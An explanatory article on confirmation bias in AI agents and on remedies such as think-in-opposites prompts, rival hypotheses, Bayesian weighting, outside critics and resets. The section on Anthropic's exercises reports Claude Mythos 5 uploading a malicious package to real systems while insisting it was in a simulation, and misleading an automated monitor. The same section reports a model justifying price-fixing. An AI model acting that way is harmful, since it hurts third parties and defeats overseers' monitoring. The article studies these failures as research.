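ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one failed prediction can refute a theory, and a player who isn't sure can often repeat the test. In the shop, the old price appears only now and then, so the agent can easily dismiss it as a leftover from the cache.

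The clear feedback in ARC-AGI-3 could hide a bias that would matter elsewhere. In Rabin and Schrag's model, misreading contrary signals does much less harm when the signals are clear, so an agent prone to misreading them could score almost perfectly in ARC-AGI-3 and still get stuck when diagnosing a real fault. The player also gets a signal when it has won a level. A scientific agent has to decide for itself when it has the answer, and it can stop too soon if it believes a wrong hypothesis.

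Anthropic reported that in several cybersecurity exercises, its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

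Anthropic tested how the model was reading this evidence by showing the same outputs, one at a time and without the rest of the run, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This is one of the most direct demonstrations that a recent model's context can bias how it interprets evidence. But the context included the original instructions, the task and everything the model had done so far, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own hypothesis.

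Mythos 5 may also have kept the simulation hypothesis because it made the attack seem harmless. When Anthropic edited the run to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes sounded more certain than it was. Its apparently stubborn belief may therefore have been partly an excuse to finish the task.

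A second model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped attacking, but when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise, it usually carried on. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted that the target was simulated.

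Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, had already described milder cases of biased reasoning. In one case, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. The company reports that such reasoning has generally become less common in its released models, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least of it on a new test. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, these two models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it's unclear from this test whether they would recognise a real system.

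## Does asking for disconfirming evidence help?

Mythos 5 kept reading new evidence as part of a simulation. One simple remedy is to tell an agent to look for evidence that it is wrong. General reminders achieve little. When He and colleagues told models to consider that they might be wrong, belief entrenchment barely changed. But psychologists have found more specific instructions that help people with Wason's number-rule game, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on language models.

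### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models in 11 settings, six with thinking mode and five without. Every setting used the same 80 games. In each game, the model received three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. In each of 45 turns, it then guessed the rule and tested three new numbers. It learned whether each test fitted the rule, but never whether a guess was right. The model won if any of its guesses was correct.

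The starting numbers always fitted at least four rules. For instance, 97, 67 and 37 are prime, positive and in decreasing order, so a model that guesses "decreasing primes" still has to find out which part of its guess matters. The scaffold deleted the model's reasoning after each turn and let it reread only its guesses, its tests and the answers, which amounts to a simple hypothesis memory.

The researchers measured bias as the ratio of negative tests to positive ones, so 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive tests. Another model turned each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next test fitted the guess. This is more reliable than FalsifyBench's method, where each model classified its own tests. A human check of 200 classifications confirmed 197.

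In one example, the starting numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule is "all even". With the ordinary prompt, the model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes both times, and keeps its guess.

The first alternative prompt, Think-in-Opposites, comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023), an experiment with people. It tells the model to pick one feature of the example numbers and test numbers with the opposite feature. The feature is probably irrelevant if the answer is still yes, and may be crucial if the answer is no. In the published transcript, the model again guesses that the last two numbers must be equal, but now it tests 2, 4, 6, where they differ. All three are even, so the answer should be yes, which refutes the guess. (The transcript has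 "no", apparently a misprint.) The model switches to "all even" and tests 3, 4, 6, which has one odd number.

The second prompt, Dual-Goal, asks the model for two rules, one for sets of numbers that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other sets, called MED. The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. In the example, the model guesses that the last two numbers are equal in DAX sets and different in MED sets. It tests 2, 4, 6, which should be MED by its own rules, and the answer is DAX. It switches to "all even" for DAX and "not all even" for MED, then tests 2, 4, 5 and gets MED. When the model tests a set that fits its MED rule, it runs a positive test of that rule and a negative test of its DAX rule, so Dual-Goal can produce negative tests even from a model that still prefers positive ones.

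### Which models gained?

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the average rate of finding the rule from 42% to 56%. Those figures match only the results for the six thinking settings, averaged over the two prompts. Over all 11 settings, the rate rose from 32% to 39%. The table shows the averages for each group.

| Prompt | Thinking: games won | Thinking: negative tests per positive test | No thinking: games won | No thinking: negative tests per positive test |
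|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

With thinking enabled, every model won more games with each of the new prompts. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had one of the smallest gains, from 73% to 78%. When models ran without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised win rates slightly, but Dual-Goal lowered them, cutting Qwen3-32B's from 33% to 10%. Neither prompt significantly changed how often these models ran negative tests.

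The format may explain the weak results. Models had to answer in a line or two, and those without thinking mode wrote only about 5 to 25 tokens per turn, which left them no room to pick out a feature and work out its opposite. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o won nine games, all on its first guess, so its tests never led it to the rule. Qwen3-32B's trouble with Dual-Goal also began before it had tested anything, because its first guess was right in 10% of games instead of 23%. A model without thinking mode might do better if the prompt let it write out its reasoning.

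The thinking models may have gained partly by reasoning for longer. With Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn. But QwQ-32B wrote 17% less with Think-in-Opposites and still won 59% of its games, up from 50%, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Training a model to test this way

Someone has to write such a prompt for each new task, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the habit into two Qwen models. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a "student" that saw only the ordinary prompt to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of tests. They didn't train the student to imitate the teacher's guesses, and they used games the teacher lost as well as those it won. In one version, the teacher was instead a larger model that used the ordinary prompt.

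| Student | Teacher | Games won | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

After training, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the special prompt as the untrained model did with it (61%). The small model's gain from imitating itself was not quite statistically significant.

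The habit transferred only partly to a different task. In the Blicket task, which psychologists devised to study how children learn about causes, a machine turns on when certain objects are placed on it. The player must work out which objects matter and how they combine, such as whether one is enough or all are needed. Training on number games raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77%, while an adapted Think-in-Opposites prompt raised it to 86% without training. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from training. The version that had nearly tripled its wins in the number game went from 32% to 38% in the Blicket task, a difference within the margin of error.

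Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the models hard mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them retry up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the untrained model, and 40% on BeyondAIME, compared with 30%. Both differences were narrowly significant (p ≈ 0.04 for each). The larger model improved from 73% to 80% on AIME and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, but neither change was significant.

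The untrained model's 33% is surprisingly low, since Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved about 71% of AIME 2025 problems without retries. Something in the newer setup probably lowered the score, perhaps a limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Training on number games, which need much shorter reasoning, could have helped the model finish within that limit. The researchers also didn't test a student trained with the ordinary prompt on the mathematics problems, which would have shown whether thinking in opposites mattered. The result is promising, but it's weak evidence that the training made the model less likely to stick to its wrong answers.

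### Less bias or better tests?

Several results suggest that which negative tests an agent runs matters more than how many it runs. The prompts may still have helped by reducing bias, since in the thinking settings they raised both the number of wins and the ratio of negative to positive tests. Settings with higher ratios also tended to have more wins.

Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-32B raised its win rate from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Qwen3-8B doubled its wins by imitating the larger model's ordinary tests, with no significant change in its ratio. Dual-Goal raised the ratio in the thinking settings twice as much as Think-in-Opposites did, but won only about two percentage points more games.

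In a side experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen models a list of 12 possible rules and let them make five guesses and four tests. Guessing five different rules at random would succeed 42% of the time. In the two larger models, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests to about 2, but the success rate stayed at 79% for Qwen3-14B and rose only from 77% to 79% for Qwen3-32B. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. The researchers suggest that the game was too simple for the choice of tests to make much difference.

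The list itself may have had a larger effect on the choice of tests. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-32B's ratio was 1.00 when it had the list and 0.14 in the main experiment. The two games differed in other ways, including length, but the gap between the ratios suggests that a lack of other ideas contributes to one-sided testing, as it may have in FalsifyBench.

The benefit also depended on the kind of rule. In the thinking settings, Dual-Goal raised average success on rules about positive and negative numbers from 14% to 72%, but success fell from 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime or ending in 1. If Dual-Goal reduced bias in general, it should have helped with both. One possible reason is that "not all positive" suggests trying a negative number, while "not all ending in 1" leaves a huge range of numbers to try.

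Research on people supports this explanation. *Opposites in Reasoning Processes* reports that success on the first attempt at Wason's game typically rises from about 20% in the standard game to over 60% when people look for two complementary rules. But in one experiment where everyone was told to find two rules, the gain depended on the example they were given of the second rule. About 75% succeeded when the example was 6-4-2, which makes the contrast between rising and falling numbers obvious. Only 36% succeeded with 9-8-1, and only 20% with 4-4-4, which points to an irrelevant contrast. The language models received no example of the second rule, so they had to come up with a useful contrast themselves.

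People can benefit even while still running positive tests. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* describes an experiment in which 2-4-6 was an example that broke the hidden rule, "decreasing numbers". Many people guessed "ascending odd numbers" and tried sets such as 3-5-7, expecting a yes, and got a no. They still preferred positive tests, but in the new setup a positive test could refute their guess.

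More varied guesses could also explain some of the models' gains, because one correct guess in 45 rounds was enough to win. Researchers could test this by adding a prompt that asks only for tests unlike the earlier ones, without mentioning opposites or contradiction. If that worked as well as Think-in-Opposites, variety would be the better explanation.

### Rejecting a theory without replacing it

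An agent that finds out its hypothesis is wrong still has to come up with a better one. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can take 200 actions in a simulated world with five regions. At the start, it learns a theory in which every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. This theory fits the first examples perfectly, but anomalies later appear in every region. In fact, several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which acts through them in turn.

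When the agents had to find the explanation themselves, the 11 models gave up the theory's central claim in 46% of episodes on average, but none of them proposed the idea that would have replaced it, the hidden individuals. Even Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which ran in their developers' own scaffolds and made about twice as many of the available discoveries, never proposed it without being told.

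The researchers then gave five of the models a falsification scaffold, which records rival explanations with their predicted results and checks which of them the agent's next test could refute. The number of episodes in which an agent only observed the world and never intervened fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But the agents made only 0.26 more discoveries on average, out of a possible 18, and the margin of error includes zero. A simpler scaffold periodically had the model summarise its best explanation, its open puzzles and the beliefs that evidence had contradicted. It added 0.23 discoveries with about a twentieth as many extra calls to the model.

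Li and colleagues made the correct explanation very hard to think of, which limited how much better tests could help. Refuting the stale-cache explanation would help more in the online shop, because an agent would probably then consider a faulty server, which is a familiar cause.

In a study of police officers, looking for contradictions also led to better tests but not better conclusions. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German officers a case based on a real wrongful conviction. After reading new evidence that made the main suspect's guilt very unlikely, some officers had to list how it supported their earlier view, and others how it contradicted it. Those who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove them wrong, but they didn't rate the innocent suspect as less guilty than the other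 group did. The officers may have had little bias to correct, because in a small pilot study, people who read only the initial evidence didn't find the suspect clearly more likely to be guilty than an unknown person.

### Can an outside critic do better?

An agent that doesn't question its own explanation might benefit from a second model that reviews its work, but the reviewer may adopt the explanation too. If the shop's agent asks for comments on "The cache is stale again. Next: find out what keeps refilling it", the reviewer may suggest better ways to find what is refilling the cache without questioning whether the cache is stale. One of Anthropic's monitors made this kind of mistake with Mythos 5.

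*Let It Go*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the broader problem "narrative lock-in". An agent mistakes a fluent, self-consistent story for the truth, and the story then shapes how it reads evidence, plans and acts. The researchers tried to trigger this in four models across eight kinds of task. They report that it is reproducible, and that critics, reflection and even user corrections often fail to stop it because they can start from the same false premise.

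Their remedy, Nexus, separates the agent that does the work from the system that supervises it. An Observer records what the agent has done, a WorldMap stores a structured record of the situation separately from the agent, and a Mentor steps in when the agent's claims don't match the evidence. In the shop, the Observer might record that the agent cleared the cache four times, the old price came back three times, and the agent never checked the server. That record contains no claim about a stale cache, so the Mentor could detect that the agent had never tested the alternative.

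The results are preliminary, according to the abstract, which gives no figures for how often lock-in occurred or how much Nexus reduced it. Experiments designed to trigger lock-in can't show how common it is in normal use. Still, it makes sense to give the reviewer facts instead of the agent's account, since fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better without the rest of the run.

A correct criticism helps only if the agent acts on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight systems on 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent diagnosed a critical problem while reviewing its own work, then reported its conclusion unchanged. The evidence against a false claim was usually in the agent's own files, but the agent never compared the claim with that evidence. Confirmation bias could explain these failures, but so could having too little time or budget left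 to redo the work.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and accept criticism too readily. *Agon* (2026) describes a research system in which the agent that refined ideas treated its reviewers' criticisms as instructions, accepting all of them without checking any. The models Kumaran and colleagues studied also gave contrary advice too much weight, so a critic that is often wrong could lead an agent to abandon a correct hypothesis.

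It may also be better to use critics sparingly. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that calls a critic only when the agent stops making progress, because frequent criticism can interrupt a run that was going well. The scaffold also checks every action the critic suggests before the agent carries it out. But an agent with a wrong hypothesis can seem to be making progress, and then the scaffold would not call the critic. This would have happened when the shop's agent cleared the cache and the right price appeared.

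### What should the request say?

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that prompting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This was true whether the prompt was a direct instruction or materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The paper's two experiments tested how people interpret new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A research review that Lenz and colleagues discuss similarly found that warnings about confirmation bias were not enough, and that asking why a theory might be wrong was more effective.

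Asking people to consider the opposite doesn't always help much. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high starting score that could inflate their ratings. This instruction lowered some ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on others.

The technique can also make people more moderate without making them better at judging evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests this could happen because people split the difference between the two possibilities, or because they feel less certain and choose a middle answer. An agent told to "be critical" could similarly write "the cache is possibly stale" and then clear the cache again.

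A more useful request would name a feature to reverse, ask for predictions before the test, and specify what the agent must do with the result. Suppose the shop's agent has seen the old price only on cached pages. An engineer could tell it to load a never-cached page 30 times, after writing down what each explanation predicts. The old price should never appear if the cache is the only cause, but it should appear about three times if one server in ten missed the update. The engineer should also tell the agent that if the old price appears even once, it must correct its notes before doing anything else, so that they no longer give "the cache is stale" as the full explanation.

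Writing the predictions first makes it harder for the agent to explain the result away, and requiring a change to the notes addresses the failure to act on known problems. But much of the benefit comes from the instruction to load an uncached page, which the engineer can give only if they already suspect that the cache might not be the cause. An agent working alone would have to think of that comparison itself, so the form of the request can't fully replace knowledge of the system.

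Researchers should also test requests for disconfirming evidence on agents whose first hypothesis is right. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, a model won if it guessed the rule at any point, even if it later abandoned that answer, so the scores couldn't reflect any harm from too much doubt. In real use, an agent that abandons a correct diagnosis may then repair the wrong thing.

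## Does it help to keep several hypotheses at once?

An agent that has written down two explanations can look on its own for a test for which they predict different results. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin advised researchers to develop several theories side by side to guard against "parental affection for a favorite theory." Chamberlin argued that holding a single theory tentatively does not prevent this affection, because it begins at the tentative stage. In 1964 the physicist John Platt turned the idea into a procedure called strong inference. The researcher lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain.

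An agent may feel no affection for its theories, but Platt's procedure would still be useful, because it also leads to better tests.

### What a rival adds to a test

If the online shop's agent considers only a stale cache, it can only predict what it should see if the cache is stale. If it also considers that one server may have missed the update, it can look for a test where the two explanations predict different results. Clearing the cache does little to separate them, because the shop will probably show the right price under either explanation. The agent can learn more by bypassing the cache and requesting the page from each of the ten servers directly. If the cache is the only problem, all ten will return the right price. If one server missed the update, that server will return the old price. The agent could have run this test at the start, but it had no reason to when the stale cache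 was its only explanation.

Two explanations can also both be true. SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, says in its summary of Chamberlin's method that the Great Lakes probably formed through a combination of stream erosion, glacial erosion and movements of the Earth's crust. In the shop, finding a bad server wouldn't prove that the cache was working properly. An agent choosing between explanations should therefore include "both" as an option.

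### A bias towards one kind of rule

The Blicket task, which Jhaveri and colleagues used to test whether their training transferred, shows what can happen when a model overlooks a whole class of explanations. The player has to work out which objects, called blickets, turn on a machine, and whether one blicket is enough (the "any" rule) or all of them must be on the machine at once (the "all" rule). GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets, in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). On each step, the agent put one object on the machine or took one off, and saw whether the machine was on. It had up to 32 steps and could stop early. It then reread the full history and said which objects were blickets.

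With eight objects there are 256 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 512 hypotheses. A program that always chose the most informative action solved every game, in an average of 12.7 steps under the "all" rule and 14.6 under the "any" rule, so the "all" rule is no harder for a player that considers both rules. But the six language models, all far behind today's best, tended to do worse under the "all" rule. The table shows the average percentage of hypotheses that each player's observations had ruled out by the end of an eight-object game.

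| Player | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program choosing the most informative action | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| Random actions | 94.4 | 87.7 |

Under the "all" rule, GPT-4o ruled out 92.4% of the 512 hypotheses on average, which left about 40 still possible. Agents that ruled out more hypotheses also answered correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across models, prompts and rules.

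The random player also did worse under the "all" rule, because it seldom had both blickets on the machine at once, so part of the gap between the rules comes from the game rather than from bias in the models. The random player's totals make it look better than it was, because it always used all 32 steps, while GPT-4o stopped after about 19.

Better evidence of bias comes from a test in which GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the informative program's observations, which ruled out all but one hypothesis. Every model improved under the "all" rule, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. In one game, objects 2 and 5 had to be on the machine together to turn it on. GPT-4o wrote that object 2 alone had turned it on, as the "any" rule would require, although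 this had never happened. It then concluded that object 5 wasn't a blicket.

Adults have a similar bias. In an experiment that psychologists first ran on people, participants see evidence that a machine follows the "all" rule, and then see three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B turns on the machine alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tries C alone. If the machine needs all its blickets, A must be a blicket, but if any blicket is enough, only C is one. Four-year-olds tended to apply the rule they had just learned and call A a blicket, while adults tended not to. Most of the models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models pick up the bias from text written by adults, but they don't test this.

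More reasoning didn't help. When OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini used more reasoning effort, they ruled out hypotheses more slowly under the "all" rule.

### Writing many rules and crossing them out

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy was to have the agent write many hypotheses before it acted. Each hypothesis was a short program that predicted whether the light would be on, and the agent could not repeat one. The scaffold ran every program on all the past observations and rejected any that got one wrong. The agent then chose an action intended to disprove the remaining hypotheses. If none remained, it wrote new ones, with the list of rejected hypotheses in its prompt. Agarwal and Yamada's method has a language model check the hypotheses and keeps no such list.

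When the starting list was lengthened from 16 hypotheses to 32, 64 and 96, the agent explored more efficiently and answered more accurately, and the gap between the two rules disappeared. A list of 96 is still only 19% of the 512 possible hypotheses, so a list chosen at random would usually leave out the true one. The method can still work because observations soon contradict the wrong hypotheses, and the agent then has more observations to guide its next list.

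Some of the improvement may have come from a hint in the new prompt to consider rules where "one or all" of the blickets had to be on the machine. The ordinary prompts included only a mention of a hidden rule. Adding the hint to an ordinary prompt would show how much the list contributed.

### Weighing hypotheses instead

In the Blicket game, one wrong prediction is enough to refute a rule. With real faults, a single result is less conclusive, and an agent that rejected an explanation after one surprise could easily reject the right one. It can give each explanation a weight instead. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this for Zendo, a game about finding the hidden rule that some arrangements of blocks follow.

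The system keeps a small pool of rules in plain English. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the results worst and leaves the best ones alone. GPT-3.5 translates each rule into code, so that the scaffold can check it against every arrangement so far. The weights then follow Bayes' rule, with shorter rules starting at an advantage:

new weight ∝ starting weight × P(results, if the hypothesis is true)

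The formula uses ∝, which means "proportional to", because the scaffold rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the shop example, a third possible explanation is that customers' browsers have saved the old page. We assume that only one of the three explanations is true. The agent requests the page directly from all ten servers, and one of them returns the old price. The probabilities below are invented, and the 5% allows for mistakes such as a request that still goes through the cache.

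| Hypothesis | Weight before | P(an old price appears) | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cache is stale | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| One server missed the update | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.89 |
| Browsers saved the old page | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by 0.32 gives the last column. The faulty server is now clearly the most probable explanation, but later results could still make the other two more probable.

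The weights can also show which test to run. Uncertainty is measured by entropy:

H = −Σ w × log₂(w)

where the sum runs over the weights w. It is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight. Before the test, H is 1.49 bits. It would fall to 0.59 if an old price appeared, which has a probability of 0.32, and to 1.00 if none did. The average is 0.32 × 0.59 + 0.68 × 1.00 = 0.87, so the agent can expect the test to provide 1.49 − 0.87 = 0.62 bits of information. Clearing the cache and reloading once would provide only about 0.03 bits, if the right price is 90% likely under the first two explanations and certain under the third. Asking the servers is therefore more than 20 times as informative.

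Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared three ways of choosing experiments. After seven experiments, the system judged whether eight new arrangements followed the rule. Guessing would get four right on average, and people averaged 5.26.

| How the system chose experiments | Average number right (of 8) |
|---|---|
| The model read its hypotheses and suggested a good experiment | 4.72 |
| At random | 5.84 |
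| Highest expected information | 6.55 |

With a list of rival hypotheses in the prompt, the model chose tests worse than chance selection did. The gain came from calculating what each hypothesis predicted. Picking the best of ten random experiments also scored 6.55, so it didn't matter whether the model had proposed them. Newer models may be able to compare these predictions in their own reasoning, but the result is a good reason to have the scaffold do it where it can.

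### Rivals in an agent's notes

Most agents can't turn their explanations into code, so recent memory designs store competing hypotheses as text. Liu proposes one called SLEUTH, in which the agent rewrites three lists after every search. The first contains facts with their sources. The second ranks possible answers by confidence and lists the facts that support and contradict each one, which Hypothesizer's memory did not record. The third contains open questions, and the most important one determines the next search.

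Liu removed parts of the notes to see what each contributed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 405 questions that required four linked facts.

| What the notes contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No structured notes | 42.0 |
| Facts | 49.9 |
| Facts and hypotheses | 48.9 |
| Facts and open questions | 47.7 |
| All three | 53.1 |

Most of the gain came from writing down facts, and adding hypotheses alone brought no improvement. The full set beat facts alone by 3.2 points, or about 13 questions. Liu reports a significance test for SLEUTH's advantage over the agent without notes, but not for this smaller difference.

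Another version of the agent searched for evidence that would distinguish between its hypotheses, as Platt would have advised, but it got only 47.2% right. Liu explains that often only one plausible answer was left by the middle of a search, so the agent invented rivals and wasted turns eliminating them. This is weak evidence about fault-finding, where several causes may be plausible until late, but it shows that requiring rival hypotheses can hurt performance.

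Keeping hypotheses open can also make it hard to stop. SLEUTH initially ran out of turns on 24.7% of the questions, and in 92% of those cases the right answer had already appeared in its history. A message after 70% of the turns, telling SLEUTH to answer from what it had, raised its score from 49.1% to 53.1%. GPT-5.5 had a related problem in ARC-AGI-3, where it recognised useful possibilities but didn't commit to a plan.

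SLEUTH also never withdraws a fact, so keeping a list of rival hypotheses does not protect it against a guess it has recorded as a fact. One question depended on where someone went to work during the California gold rush. The agent recorded that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, which was true, but the question was about Sacramento. The agent never considered that reading and gave the wrong answer.

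Takahara and Mizoguchi try to control how an agent's confidence changes. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, a reason and a testable prediction. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and the log keeps every earlier value. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a contrary result and marked it as refuted.

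An engineer could use such a log to see whether an agent had counted the same evidence three times or become more confident without giving a reason. But the agent chooses each new probability itself and certifies that its own evidence is sound, so a biased agent could misread a result and still follow the protocol when recording it.

In tests of the protocol, agents running on GPT-5.5 had to explain which crystal structures a simulation program favoured. Evidence raised the probability of some hypotheses from below 0.5 to above it and moved others the opposite way, but no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported".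 The study measured how agents used the protocol but doesn't establish whether the protocol made their conclusions more accurate.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

A program can update the probability of each hypothesis if someone supplies the likelihoods. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested this on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning research in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent hears a sound that correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. It can then listen again, which loses 1 point, or open a door, which earns 10 points if the tiger isn't there and loses 100 if it is.

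After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is a bad bet, worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

and opening it is worth about 6.7 points. A patient agent should therefore listen again.

In the experiment, a program calculated this probability and showed it to GPT-4o in place of the history. The agent listened 1.45 extra times on average and avoided the tiger in 38 of 40 games. When GPT-4o received only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately every time and avoided the tiger in 32 games. Its choices and results were the same when it kept a description of its beliefs in words.

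The advantage is uncertain. In a separate run with the same settings, the agent with the program succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%). The comparison with written beliefs is also weak, because the agent with written beliefs got the same accuracy scores as it would have by always giving the two doors equal probability. Chattopadhayay and Halder recorded equal probabilities whenever they couldn't extract numbers from the text, so the agent may have had beliefs that the scoring missed.

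The program needs a complete list of possible situations and the probability of every observation in each. The designer of a game can provide these, but the shop's agent would have to guess them. Because the model receives only the probabilities, it couldn't detect a result that fits none of the listed situations.

### When the right explanation is missing

Bayes' rule can make an agent confident in the least bad of several wrong explanations. Suppose the shop's database contains a duplicate entry with the old price, which none of the three hypotheses in the earlier table allows for. The agent then finds a result that has a probability of 2% if the cache is stale and 0.1% under each of the other two hypotheses. With starting weights of 0.5 for the stale cache and 0.3 and 0.2 for the others, the weight on the stale cache rises to 0.95, even though the result was unlikely under that hypothesis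 too.

An agent can guard against this by reserving some weight for "something else". If it had given that option 0.1 at the start, reduced the other weights in proportion, and assumed that an unknown cause would produce such a result 30% of the time, the weight on "something else" would have risen to 0.76 and the weight on the cache would have fallen to 0.23. The 30% is a guess, since nobody can calculate how likely a result is under an unnamed explanation. But even a rough figure would give the agent a reason to look for new ideas.

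*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained system that can reserve weight in this way when it passes candidate answers from one step to the next. The system answered more accurately than four other methods in all eight comparisons. On one set of yes/no questions, it scored 83.1%, against 78.7% for the next best. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the reserved weight helped. The list of named candidates is also fixed, so the system can signal that an answer is missing but can't add it.

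Asking the same model for more hypotheses may not produce the one that is missing. If the shop's agent doesn't think of the servers, it might list a stale cache, a second stale cache and a cache that expires too late. All three imply that pages served without a cache will show the right price, so comparing them wouldn't lead the agent to check the servers. This may also be why recording rival explanations helped so little in Li and colleagues' simulated world. An engineer can at least check whether the listed hypotheses predict different results for any test the agent could run, since hypotheses that no available test can distinguish amount to one in practice.

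Long lists also take more computation. In the Blicket game, each extra object doubles the number of hypotheses, so 20 objects would allow more than two million. Comparing ten explanations on ten possible tests takes 100 predictions, which is fast for a program but slow if each prediction needs a call to a model. SLEUTH usually kept only about two hypotheses at a time, but its notes still made it cost a third to a half more to run than the agent without them. A short list may be enough, as it was for Cross and colleagues' game-playing agent.

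## When should an agent discard its notes and start again?

An engineer can also deal with a wrong hypothesis by deleting it. A reset removes some or all of the text an agent has been working from, so the model has to form its explanation again. But the deleted text may include the evidence against the hypothesis, and the new run may repeat the mistake.

### Four kinds of reset

Suppose the online shop's agent has cleared the cache four times and made cached pages expire sooner. The old price has come back three times, but the agent still lists the cache as the cause in its notes.

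| Reset | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the context, keep the notes | "The cache is stale", and anything else it wrote down | Raw results and past reasoning that never reached the notes |
| Keep the observations, drop the hypotheses | A log of what it did and which prices appeared | The stale-cache explanation, and any better ideas it had noted |
| Roll back to an earlier step | Its context and notes as they stood at that step | Everything it has learned since |
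| Restart fully | The owner's original request | Everything else |

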